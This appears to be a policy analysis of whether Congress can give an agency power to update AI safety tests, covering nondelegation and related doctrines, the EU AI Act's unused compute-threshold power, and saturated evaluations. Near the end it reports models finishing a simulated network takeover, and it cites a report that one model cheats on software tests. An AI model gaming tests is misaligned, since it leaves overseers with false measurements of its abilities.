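Supreme Court rulings suggest that Congress can give an agency a standing power to update AI safety tests if it writes the statute carefully. Those rulings concern similar powers over air pollution, power plants and telephone services. No court has settled the question for AI, because Congress has not passed an AI law that gives an agency this power. A company that the NSA kept off the market, or whose model failed a test that ARI's regulator had chosen, would have good reason to sue. It could argue that Congress may not delegate such a decision to officials, or that Congress had not done so. State legislatures delegate under their own constitutions, so the Supreme Court's rulings do not decide what California or New York may do.

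Two invented clauses show how much the wording matters. The broad clause is a single sentence: "The agency shall regulate dangerous AI." The detailed clause has five parts:

1. No developer may release a covered model that gives novices serious help in making biological or chemical weapons, or that can disable critical infrastructure through a cyberattack.
2. The agency shall set by rule the tests for these dangers and the results that bar a model's release.
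3. In setting a limit, the agency shall weigh the likelihood and scale of the harm, the uncertainty of the test, the help that people can already get elsewhere, and the cost of delaying useful models.
4. The agency shall review every test and limit once a year. It may replace a test with one that measures something different, if the new test tracks the same danger better.
5. The agency may issue a replacement as an interim final rule. It must then take comments for 60 days and issue a final rule within 180 days.

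### How much Congress must decide itself

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress cannot give that power away. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has upheld a statute against this objection if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both in 1935, as the *Harvard Law Review* notes in its comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. One of those laws let the President ban shipments of certain petroleum products but set no criterion for doing so. The other let him approve codes of conduct for almost any industry, with little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving the economy.

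*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is probably the closest precedent for AI testing. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set limits on common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Industry groups argued that the Act gave the EPA no intelligible principle for deciding how much harm to tolerate. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Justice Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and wrote that Congress does not have to specify how much of a harm is too much. An agency choosing between 10 and 15 percentage points in the virology example would be making the same kind of decision.

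Scalia added two qualifications. First, Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. It needs to give hardly any when an agency is defining a "country elevator", a type of grain store, but a substantial amount when the agency is setting limits that affect the whole economy. Second, if a statute contains no principle, the agency can't fix that by adopting sensible limits of its own, so a court could strike down even an excellent rule written under the broad clause.

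In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), four Justices showed interest in a stricter test. The case concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how registration duties applied to people whose sex offences predated it. The Court upheld the law, but Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself, but can leave an agency to "fill up the details" or to find the facts on which a rule depends. Justice Alito voted to uphold the law but said he was willing to reconsider the doctrine in a later case.

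In *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court declined by six votes to three to adopt a stricter test. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that the statute set no objective limit on the payments and let the FCC redefine the programme at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*.

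Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, found enough guidance in the requirement that contributions be "sufficient" for the programme. She compared it to asking a friend to order enough food for five people. A friend who ordered 500 boxes of pizza would not be following the instruction. The majority also refused to require a numerical cap. Such a rule would allow Congress to let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, but would forbid a tight limit expressed in words. Under this decision, the Constitution does not require statutory limits on AI to be numerical, though defenders of such limits can still prefer numbers for political reasons.

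The decision also directly supports a power to update. The statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC must redefine periodically as technology advances. Kagan noted that a law promising every home a landline would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could fund new services because it still had to apply the same criteria, which require a service to be essential, widely used and affordable. The detailed clause is similar because the forbidden help stays the same when the agency replaces the test.

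ARI's proposal to let a regulator add risk domains is less legally secure. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to add "principles" to those in its statute because the additions could only further constrain the agency's discretion and could not change what it may fund or who may benefit. A new AI risk domain, by contrast, would place a new duty on companies. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting the regulator add only dangers comparable in severity to those listed in the statute.

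The broad clause would be vulnerable even under the current test. Courts have upheld phrases as vague as "public interest", but they found guidance in the rest of the statute, and the broad clause has no surrounding statute. It doesn't define "dangerous" or indicate whether the agency may fine a company, license it or ban its products. A court might strike the clause down, or save it by reading it narrowly, since judges prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem. A narrow reading might take away most of the agency's power.

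The detailed clause should pass easily. Under the stricter test in the *Gundy* dissent, its weak point would be the word "serious", because the agency decides how much help counts as serious. If Congress set a number instead, such as a 10-point limit on the help a model gives novices, the agency would mainly be finding a fact. Courts might look more closely at a delegation backed by criminal penalties, although in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court upheld a power to ban new drugs temporarily.

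### Powers that Congress must grant clearly

A statute can contain an intelligible principle and still not give the agency the power it claims. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it.

The Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually taken this to mean equipment or methods that made each plant cleaner. In 2015 it set limits that would have shifted electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court ruled that a vague phrase in a little-used section did not authorize such a change, especially since Congress had repeatedly declined to enact something similar.

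In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court rejected tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law. The law let him "regulate" imports, and six Justices agreed that this did not include taxing them. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, while the others thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The broad clause depends on the same verb, so a company could argue that a power to "regulate" AI does not include a power to keep a model off the market. It might win whether or not the court applied the doctrine.

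The detailed clause expressly authorises the agency to set results that bar release, so the answer there is clear. The doctrine is a greater risk for officials who stretch an older law to cover AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval for frontier models. Anthropic could have raised the same objection to Lutnick's licence demand of June 2026. The government could reasonably have replied that the demand concerned national security, where Justice Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine should not normally apply.

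### Who decides what the words mean

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, and give the agency's view weight only to the extent that its reasoning persuades them. Justice Kagan warned in dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in questions such as which rules will constrain AI development. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls this warning somewhat exaggerated, because Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

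Van Arsdale and Frazier cite the federal pesticide law as an example of such a grant. It defines a "pest" to include any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one. A court reviewing that kind of decision asks whether the official stayed within the statute's boundaries and reasoned properly, not whether the judge would have chosen the same organism.

Suppose an agency bars a model that raises novices' success rate by 8 percentage points. Under the broad clause, the company could argue that "dangerous" means a rise of at least 20 points, and a judge would have to decide which reading was better. Under the detailed clause, the judge would mainly check whether the agency had weighed the listed factors and explained its choice. The word "serious" would still limit that choice, because if the agency set a threshold of 0.1 points, the company could argue that no sensible reader would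 call that serious help.

An express grant can also be too narrow. *Legal Considerations* points out that an agency with permission to update a compute threshold might not be able to consider anything else, even after a technical breakthrough had made compute a useless measure. The fourth part of the detailed clause therefore lets the agency change what it measures. Without those words, officials might keep a failing test for fear of a lawsuit over its replacement.

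### Tests that outsiders write

Much of the expertise in AI testing is outside government, so an agency may want to use tests from a standards body or a private verifier. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it upheld a system in which private parties proposed rules and an agency could approve, change or reject them.

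The U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction to the FCC's fund. A private company prepares the financial projections behind the contribution rate, and the FCC reviews them and can revise them. The rate counts as approved if the FCC makes no further change within 14 days of publishing it. The Court accepted this arrangement because the FCC kept final authority.

Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would probably be lawful for a similar reason, since the bill as introduced doesn't expressly penalise a developer for rejecting their advice. If Congress made the advice compulsory, letting the Under Secretary overrule a verifier would be legally safer.

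**A rule cannot adopt future editions of an outside document.** A federal agency can make an outside document part of a rule by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The Office of the Federal Register must approve each reference, and it approves only a specific edition. Otherwise a private committee could change binding law by publishing a new edition, without public notice or any decision by the agency. An AI agency therefore could not write a rule requiring developers to use "the latest version" of an outside test.

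Congress wrote the procedure for making rules and can write exceptions to it. One exception is the drug definition that follows each new edition of the United States Pharmacopoeia. Another is for toy safety, where Congress effectively adopted a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body, and required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to incorporate later revisions. A revision becomes binding 180 days after ASTM notifies the Commission of it, unless the Commission decides within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety.

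Congress could use the toy-safety model for AI by naming an initial test and letting each new version take effect unless the agency objected in time. The drug definition is a riskier model, because new editions take legal effect without an official having to accept them. A developer could argue that Congress had given a private body the power to ban its product. This objection would not apply if the test were written by CAISI, which is part of the government.

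### The procedure for changing a test

Unless Congress provides otherwise, an agency must use notice-and-comment rulemaking to change a test it has written into a binding rule. After answering the comments, it must usually wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews rules with large economic effects. This review typically adds several months, but Congress can waive it by statute, and the office can waive it too.

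An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause" if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe an agency that relied on this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of certain crops, arguing that it could not predict the weather and the market more than a month ahead. An agency that regulates AI could similarly argue that it cannot predict what next month's models will do.

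Courts interpret the good cause exception narrowly. If officials know that their tests go out of date every year, a judge may ask why they did not start earlier. A deadline in the statute does not by itself amount to good cause, although a very short one may help. The exception suits a sudden discovery, such as a new way to make models reveal a dangerous skill, better than it suits a scheduled review.

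The fifth part of the detailed clause avoids most of this argument. Congress would authorise interim final rules in the statute, so the agency would not have to prove an emergency each time. Congress should also state what happens if the agency misses the 180-day deadline for a final rule. If the interim rule lapsed, developers might briefly have to go back to a test already known to be broken.

An agency that uses a faster procedure must still give good reasons for what it changes. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court required an agency that changes its policy to acknowledge the change and explain it. An agency that replaced the written virology test with a controlled trial would need to put its evidence on the record, including how it converted the old limit to the new test.

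Congress can also cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both chambers must pass a resolution by simple majority, and the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The agency then may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it. Cancelling one AI test could therefore leave the agency unsure whether it may use a similar one. A statute that provides for annual updates could reduce that uncertainty by specifying that the agency may set a different limit after Congress rejects one.

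### The President's power to remove officials

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by letting the President fire them only for misconduct or neglect, but it has largely lost that option. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging either. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so by 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

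Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to remove the officials who use that power. He counted writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency, and suing companies as executive powers. An AI commission that set capability limits would have at least the power to write binding rules.

The President can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Texas Standard lists the Consumer Product Safety Commission among the agencies whose protections are in doubt, so the officials who can reject a new toy standard may also have lost theirs. The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled against the removal of a Federal Reserve governor.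 The ruling was narrow, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026), and held that the administration had not let her argue her case. The Federal Reserve's special position rests on its resemblance to the first national banks, which no AI agency could claim.

*Slaughter* does not prevent Congress from delegating the power to update tests. In earlier cases of this kind, the Court struck the protection against removal from the statute and left the agency in place. The decision also makes little formal difference to the FRONTIER Act, which gives its powers to Commerce Department officials whom the President could already remove.

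Congress still has some ways to limit presidential influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote requirement would mean that every new test needed at least one minority vote, though the minority could then block an urgent test. The Court left open how far Congress can protect lower officials, and the answer could affect the scientists who run the tests.

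The Justices in the majority differed on delegation. Roberts called the power to flesh out a statute through rules "executive through and through". That view helps the case for updating, because an agency that replaced a test would be carrying out the law rather than making it. Gorsuch, who wrote separately, regards many such powers as legislative. Now that the President controls those powers, Gorsuch wants the Court to enforce the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly.

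Gorsuch also warned that delegation is hard to reverse. Congress can grant a power by simple majority, but it needs two-thirds of both chambers to take the power back if the President vetoes the repeal. ARI's nine-year expiry date would help because Congress could let the power lapse without passing a law.

### Whether approval rules restrict speech

A developer could also object under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If software is speech, requiring a company to get official approval before releasing a model resembles requiring a licence to publish. Courts call a publishing licence requirement a prior restraint and treat it with suspicion because it lets the government stop speech before anyone hears it.

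The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and wanted to publish it. Export rules classed such software as a weapon, so the government required a licence. A federal district court agreed with Bernstein that his source code, which programmers can read, was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him, but the appeals court later withdrew that opinion, and the case never reached the Supreme Court.

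Mark and Scher read the Bernstein litigation as giving much weaker protection to object code, the version of a program that instructs a machine, than to source code. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Developers could reply that researchers study and discuss weights, and that a model's outputs are text. Mark and Scher accept that the law probably protects text that people create with a model, so a limit on a model's political output would be far harder to defend than a limit on its help with weapons.

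Even if releasing a model counts as speech, they expect approval rules to survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts allow if the procedure contains enough safeguards. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and carry the burden of proof.

The detailed clause doesn't require approval, so a developer could test its own model and release it if the result was below the limit. If Congress added an approval step, it should also add a deadline and prompt court review. The American AI Security Act already has a deadline. ARI's emergency orders come closer to meeting the *Freedman* standard because the government must go to court to extend them. The FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point because court review usually has to wait for a final order.

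A law that classified AI research papers would face a much stricter test, requiring the government to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. For approval rules, however, Mark and Scher expect the slow procedures of administrative law to be a bigger obstacle than the First Amendment.

### What would settle the point

A Supreme Court ruling on an actual AI statute would settle most of these questions, and Congress could speed up that ruling. When it passed the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, it required all challenges to go straight to one appeals court. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, less than nine months after President Biden signed it. An AI statute could include a similar provision and let companies challenge the updating power as soon as the agency issued its first test.

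Congress could also prepare for a court striking down the agency's power to set its own figures. A federal law could contain default figures, as SB 1047 did, and have them apply if that happened. The defaults would become outdated, but developers would still face limits while Congress wrote a new law.

The nondelegation risk depends largely on whether two more Justices would join Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito to form a majority for a stricter test. Those three would have struck down the FCC's funding scheme in 2025. Roberts joined the *Gundy* dissent in 2019 but voted to uphold the FCC's scheme. If he and one other Justice accepted Gorsuch's argument that *Slaughter* has made delegation more dangerous, the word "serious" in the detailed clause might no longer survive a challenge. A statute with a numerical limit on the help a model may give would be more likely to survive.

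## How the European Union's power to update has worked so far

The European Union has passed a kind of law that US courts have not yet considered. Since August 2024, the AI Act has given the European Commission a standing power to change the compute threshold for the most closely supervised models. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power, although it has discussed a change since early 2025. In the meantime, Parliament and the Council took about eight months to amend the Act itself.

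The threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could harm public safety or society on a large scale. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### What the Commission may change

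Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate to the Commission the power to amend or supplement its "non-essential elements". The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. Only Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides which elements are essential. In 2012, under an earlier system of delegation, the Court annulled rules that let border guards stop and search ships at sea, because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. Unlike the American test, which mainly concerns how much guidance Congress gave, the European test bars the Commission from making some decisions however much guidance the law contains.

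A moderate change to the compute figure should be legally safe, since the AI Act expressly allows it. If the Commission raised the figure so far that no model qualified, it would in effect repeal part of the Act, and a court would probably object.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Commission therefore has a duty to make these updates but largely decides when they are needed. This power covers only part of what an American agency might receive under ARI's blueprint. The Commission can use it to change which models the strictest rules cover, but cannot use it to set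 a score that bars a model from the market.

Article 97 gives the Commission the power for five years from August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either of them can revoke the power at any time. The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act, and the act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council vetoes it within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. They can't amend the act, so a majority that wanted a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ would have to accept or reject whatever figure the Commission chose.

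The Commission can also designate a single model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results, its degree of autonomy and its number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which describes the Commission's guidelines, explains that the developer must prove this. If the argument fails, the model counts as covered from the moment it met the conditions.

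### The 10²⁵ threshold since 2023

Negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when few models besides OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that under any rule based on training compute, regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

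The number of companies has grown much less than the number of models. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts the number of companies developing these models at 5 to 15 worldwide. One company may train several models and can reuse much of its testing system for each, so counting models overstates how far the burden has spread.

DeepSeek exposed a different problem in January 2025, when models built on its V3 model competed with the best American ones even though V3's estimated training compute was a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 has 37 billion active parameters (the learned numbers a model uses at each step) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these two numbers, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

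Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, acknowledged in an interview for Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that many models had probably passed the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks. The Commission's research centre was already studying how to classify models.

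A new compute threshold can't exclude outdated models while covering dangerous newer ones that used less compute. Suppose an outdated model was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and poses little danger, while a newer one was trained with 4 × 10²⁴ and is dangerous. Any threshold low enough to cover the newer model would also cover the older one. To cover only the newer model, the Commission would need to use a measure of capability or individually designate the newer model and exempt the older one.

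Most of those who asked for a new figure wanted a higher one. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for an increase to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for 10²⁶ FLOP, if possible before the rules began to apply that August. It argued that the existing figure covered less capable models than legislators had intended. But the proposed figure would also have exempted all the leading models of 2024.

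The Commission planned to brief member states on an update at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. The meeting moved to 24 October, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*. An internal note from early February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the systemic-risk criteria became a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The benchmarks Regnier wanted alongside the threshold may therefore take longer than the threshold review.

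Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but in April it still had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The official text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still contained the 10²⁵ threshold, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by December.

The Commission seems not to have designated any model by decision, though this is less certain. No designation is widely known, and the scientists who can recommend one took up their posts only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The same source lists evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control among the topics of their November meeting, but mentions neither the threshold nor a designation.

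### The amending regulation of 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026 and adopted the text in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The regulation took effect on 27 July.

Late technical standards were one reason for the changes. The AI Act places detailed duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).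 The first standard, which covers how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models.

This experience supports the warning by Schuett and colleagues that standards bodies can be slow. It also shows that late technical work can delay a statute. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but most of the standards were missing, so legislators postponed the duties to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

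The Commission had proposed a more flexible approach, in which the duties would start after it confirmed that standards and other aids were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. Its presentation to member states, *AI Omnibus* (2025), defended this over simply moving the dates. Legislators rejected the proposal and set fixed dates that don't depend on the standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. This gives companies a date to plan for, but legislators may have to amend the law again if the standards are still missing in 2027.

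The regulation also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council could have changed the 10²⁵ figure in the same regulation but did not. This doesn't show that they approved of it, because the Commission could change it alone and had preferred to handle it separately from the wider reforms.

The legislature finished a long and contentious text in about eight months, while the Commission had spent nearly two years considering one number, the compute threshold. A defender of statutory limits could argue that this weakens the case for delegation. But the legislature had to finish by 2 August 2026, or companies would have faced duties without the standards they needed. Leaving the compute threshold unchanged for another year has no comparable consequence.

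### What can change without a delegated act

The Commission has several other ways to change how the rules work, and it has used most of them.

| Instrument | What it can change | Who can stop it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending regulation | Any part of the Act | Parliament or Council | In force since July 2026 |
| Delegated act under Article 51(3) | Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | Parliament or Council, by veto | None known |
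| Designation under Annex XIII | Whether the strictest rules cover a particular model | A court, if the developer sues | None known |
| Guidelines | The Commission's reading of the Act | Nobody in advance, but courts need not follow them | In use since July 2025 |
| Code of Practice | How companies that sign it test models and manage risk | Companies can decline to sign | In use since July 2025 |
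| Implementing act under Article 92 | How the Commission gets access to models and appoints outside experts | A committee of member states | Published in draft |

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of tasks it can perform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a numerical threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, images or video. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission set the threshold without giving Parliament or the Council a veto. The threshold isn't binding, but a company that ignored it would risk a dispute with the Commission, which can fine it.

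Guidelines can also affect which models cross the 10²⁵ threshold by determining which computation counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate artificial text for the training data. The model falls under the strictest rules only if both count, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. In their submission, the lobbyists asked the Commission to exclude computation used to generate training data, which would have narrowed the Act's reach without changing the threshold. Pinsent Masons reports that the AI Office has also used a third of 10²⁵ FLOP to determine when a company that modifies another firm's model takes on the duties for systemic risk.

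Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice between October 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies and many others. Its safety chapter commits developers of systemic-risk models to testing that is at least "state of the art". This commitment can become stricter without anyone rewriting it. In the virology example, once other laboratories had moved to controlled trials, a developer that still relied on the written test might be breaking its commitment. But someone must decide what the state of the art is, and developers still set their own capability limits, though the AI Office judges whether these are adequate.

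The Commission can also tighten the Code by publishing interpretations of it. Its October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report adds a detailed checklist but leaves the Code's wording unchanged. The AI Office works even less formally, through letters. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent those requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported in October that, according to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, about ten companies had received questions on safety, along with guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models.

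A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signing also gives less legal protection than following an official standard, because only a standard creates a presumption of compliance.

**Rules on model evaluations.** Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's documents don't show whether it complies or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. An implementing act, which sets uniform procedures for applying a law, must set out the details. Under the draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission could demand a model's source code and weights, and all the access the developer's employees have. It could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal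 what the testers were doing.

These rules would create no new safety duties, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. But the Commission could choose a new method for each evaluation, which would give it considerable freedom to update tests. If an evaluation revealed a serious systemic risk, Article 93 would let the Commission ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and a developer that refused could be fined. The EU may therefore be able to keep its tests current even if the compute threshold never changes. The drawback is that developers can't know in advance which results would lead the Commission to ask for a model to be restricted or withdrawn.

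### Institutional slowness or a choice for stability

The Commission has been late with much of its other work on the AI Act, which suggests that updating the threshold is another delayed task. The Code of Practice, due on 2 May 2025, appeared ten weeks late. Guidelines on high-risk systems were due in February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft in May and had not adopted a final version by 20 November. The scientific panel started work ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The AI Office also had limited staff and many other duties.

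Supporters of the other reading can argue that keeping the threshold fixed is useful while enforcement begins. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. If it had raised the threshold that summer, some companies would have left the strictest category just as the first requests for information went out. European lawmakers showed that they value predictability by choosing fixed dates, and the Commission could correct individual mistakes through designations and rebuttals. Keeping the threshold also added little supervisory work, since the strictest rules still applied to only about 5 to 15 companies.

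Predictability is a weak reason not to raise the threshold, because few companies would complain about losing duties they had planned for. It is a better reason not to lower it, because a developer might then come under new duties after it had started training. The best argument for leaving it unchanged is that a higher threshold could exempt models that still need supervision, and nobody has yet agreed on a measure of capability to replace the threshold.

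Officials can also cite stability as a reason for delay, so the two readings overlap. When the Commission was about to miss its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk systems, a senior Commission official said the guidelines needed more work to provide legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the Commission has been slow, or at least undecided, about changing the compute threshold. It said in 2025 that the threshold should change over time, and it made reviewing it a priority in 2026, which would be odd if it had already decided to keep the figure. In May 2026 it published a review of the Act's list of high-risk uses and concluded that the list needed no immediate changes, but it appears to have published no similar conclusion about the threshold.

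The wording of the power probably contributed. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the amending regulation requires the Commission to adopt certain other delegated acts by 2 August 2027, on how the AI Act overlaps with product safety laws, but Article 51(3) sets no deadline that a court could enforce. In 2015 an EU court ruled against the Commission for missing a deadline to adopt criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones, after Sweden sued. The Commission still took almost two more years to adopt the criteria for the products concerned. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to prove that a change had become "necessary".

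### What would settle the point

The Commission could settle most of this by publishing the results of its threshold review. A reasoned decision to keep the 10²⁵ threshold, made before the first enforcement actions, would support the view that the Commission chose stability. Drafts of a delegated act that officials had left unfinished for months would suggest that it was slow, and a journalist or researcher could request them under the EU's rules on access to documents.

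The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. If it added how many rebuttals it had accepted and how many models it had designated below the threshold, outsiders could tell whether decisions on individual models were making up for an old threshold. If several capable models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP reached the market and the Commission designated none of them, a wish to keep the threshold stable would be a poor explanation, because the Commission can designate a model without changing the threshold.

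Article 97 requires the first scheduled report on the power at least nine months before its five-year term ends, or by about November 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that more than 100 models will have passed the threshold by the end of that year.

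## How quickly AI safety tests go out of date, and how long rules take

Nobody has yet agreed on a capability test to replace the EU's compute threshold. Many tests exist, but in 2026 several of the best-known ones stopped working. Models reached the top of the scale, the questions contained errors, or scores depended on the software around the model or on how testers counted cheating. An agency with standing power to update tests would have to deal with all of these problems. Writing an ordinary US rule can take longer than some of these tests lasted.

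### Tests that models have outgrown

UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the later version also completed AISI's only other such simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

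AISI's shorter hacking tasks left even less room to measure further improvement. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert more than eight hours.

METR has had the same problem with software tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task the model would complete half the time. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called the larger set "nearly saturated". Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

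METR published a new version on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on which models do worse. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the update, also says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

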